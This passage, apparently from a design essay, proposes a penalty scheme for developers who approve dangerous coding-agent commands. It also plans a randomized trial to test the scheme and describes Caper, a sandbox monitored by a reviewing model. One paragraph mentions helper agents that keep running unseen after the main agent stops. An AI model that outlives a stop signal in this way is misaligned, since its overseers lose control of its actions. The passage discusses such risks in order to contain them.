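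### Stopping the agent halfway

The product should tell the user where the next safe stopping point is and apply any restriction there, so that it doesn't leave customer records split between two databases.

Software can undo some unfinished work. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, which runs each command in an isolated container, shows the effects to a reviewing model and restores the earlier state if the model blocks the command. In tests where the danger was hidden inside a tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless.

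Caper can't undo effects outside the container, so it cuts off outside network access. The developer's live database is outside any such container, so her agent should move the records in small batches that either finish completely or change nothing. It should also keep a list of finished batches so that she or a colleague can resume the work.

An agent may also have started other agents to help it. Reid and colleagues warn that these helpers can keep running unseen after the main agent stops. A restriction has to reach all of them, and a time limit on each helper is a backup if the stop signal fails.

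If the safe stopping point is hours away, the product should let the task finish and apply the restriction to the next task, unless the remaining steps are dangerous.

### The route back, appeals and emergencies

In the review exercise, the user examines ten commands from past incidents and ordinary work and decides which to refuse. Passing restores her access by showing that she has the skill she needs, which is more useful than making her wait. But people look harder when they know that some of the commands are bad, so she could pass and be skimming again the next day. Her strikes therefore stay on the record until they expire, even if she passes.

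Suspending a strike while a user contests it protects users from losing access because of an error. Some users will contest every strike to delay the next step. An employer can tolerate this delay if an engineer answers each appeal within an hour or two, so it should apply the scheme only to as many users as it can answer that quickly.

Rules for emergencies could follow Google's controls on its own production services. Google grants elevated access temporarily and for specific reasons, and wants people to use direct access only when responding to an emergency. For its most basic services, a security team checks every case. The developer's employer could likewise have a security team check each declared emergency. If one team declares five a week, either its systems have serious problems or it is using the exception to avoid the scheme. The classifier's absolute bans, such as the one on sending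 secrets outside the company, still apply during an emergency.

### Designing the trial

The company should randomly assign half of the users to the scheme and leave the other half's prompts unchanged for 12 weeks. All users should do their own work and know that the study includes test prompts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the amount of freedom developers gave agents varied much more between developers than between activities, so the company should balance the groups by past use of autonomous and bypass modes.

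In the last two weeks of the trial, each user sees one planted test prompt, and approving it never leads to a strike. Because the test is separate from the strikes, the company can see whether people who have learned to answer check questions also refuse dangerous commands. Testing at the end shows whether any improvement lasts.

The number of users needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

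where *p*₁ is the share of planted prompts that users catch without the scheme and *p*₂ is the share they catch with it. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For a rise from 13.6%, the rate among Anthropic's testers, to 20%, the calculation is

*n* = 7.85 × (0.1175 + 0.1600) / 0.0041 ≈ 530

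The trial therefore needs about 1,060 users, close to the number of testers Anthropic hired. Even if it succeeded, users would still miss four in five dangerous commands, so the company would need its classifier and backups as much as before.

The real baseline may differ because the developer sees only a few high-risk prompts and is working on her own company's data. If users already catch 40%, detecting the same 6.4-point rise requires about 940 users per group. A small pilot with unchanged prompts would show which baseline to use.

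The company should count a planted prompt as missed if the user never saw it because she had left or switched to bypass mode. Otherwise the scheme could appear to make users more careful when it had only driven careless ones away. Suppose 20% of users in the scheme leave or bypass the prompts, nobody in the other group does, and those who remain in the scheme catch 20% of planted prompts. The scheme's overall catch rate is then 16%, and detecting the difference from the other group's 13.6% takes about 3,430 users per group.

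Colleagues also influence one another. A developer under the scheme may warn teammates whose prompts are unchanged about the check questions. The company can assign whole teams instead of individuals, but it then needs more users because teammates behave alike. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates' results, it needs 45% more users, or about 770 per group.

A third group should get the check questions and feedback but no restrictions. Without it, the company can't tell whether people improved because they might lose access or because they saw their mistakes. Detecting a difference between 20% and 17% would take about 2,630 users per group, so only a large vendor or several employers working together could run the test.

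### What to measure and when to stop

| Outcome | How to measure it | Reason to stop early |
|---|---|---|
| Planted prompts caught | Share of all assigned users who refuse the dangerous command | None, because the tests come at the end |
| Real harm | Incidents at least as serious as deleting production data, graded without knowledge of the user's group | One serious incident that the scheme caused |
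| Delays to legitimate work | Time from request to completion for high-risk changes that proved sound | More than one change in 20 held up for over an hour |
| Moves to bypass mode | Share of sessions that start with permission checks off | A share ten percentage points above the other group's |
| Departures | Users who stop using the agent for two weeks, with a survey asking what they use now | A share ten percentage points above the other group's |

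To measure real harm, the company could use Anthropic's severity scale, on which 0 is a fully reversible local action, 7 is deleting rows from a production database and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. A trial of 1,060 people is too small to show whether the scheme reduces such harm. If one user in 1,000 had a serious incident during the trial, detecting a 50% drop in that rate would take about 47,000 users per group. A small trial can still reveal harm the scheme itself causes, such as a half-finished migration or a late security fix.

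People who don't work on the product should monitor these outcomes every week and have the authority to pause the trial. The Philadelphia trial of the nearly hard stop ended because four treatments were delayed. The limits for delays, bypass mode and departures are matters of judgement, but the company should set them before it sees any results.

When the trial ends, the company should drop the scheme if catches rose by less than about two percentage points. With 530 users per group, the margin of error is about 4.5 points, so a result that small would make the hoped-for 6.4-point improvement unlikely. A rise of four points would be inconclusive and would justify a larger trial if the scheme had caused no serious harm.

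The scheme should also end if catches rose but the extra protection was worth less than the delays. The same applies if more users in the scheme than in the other group moved to tools with weaker automatic checks, and this cancelled the gain. If the group with feedback alone did about as well in a trial large enough to detect a difference, the company should keep the feedback and remove the restrictions.
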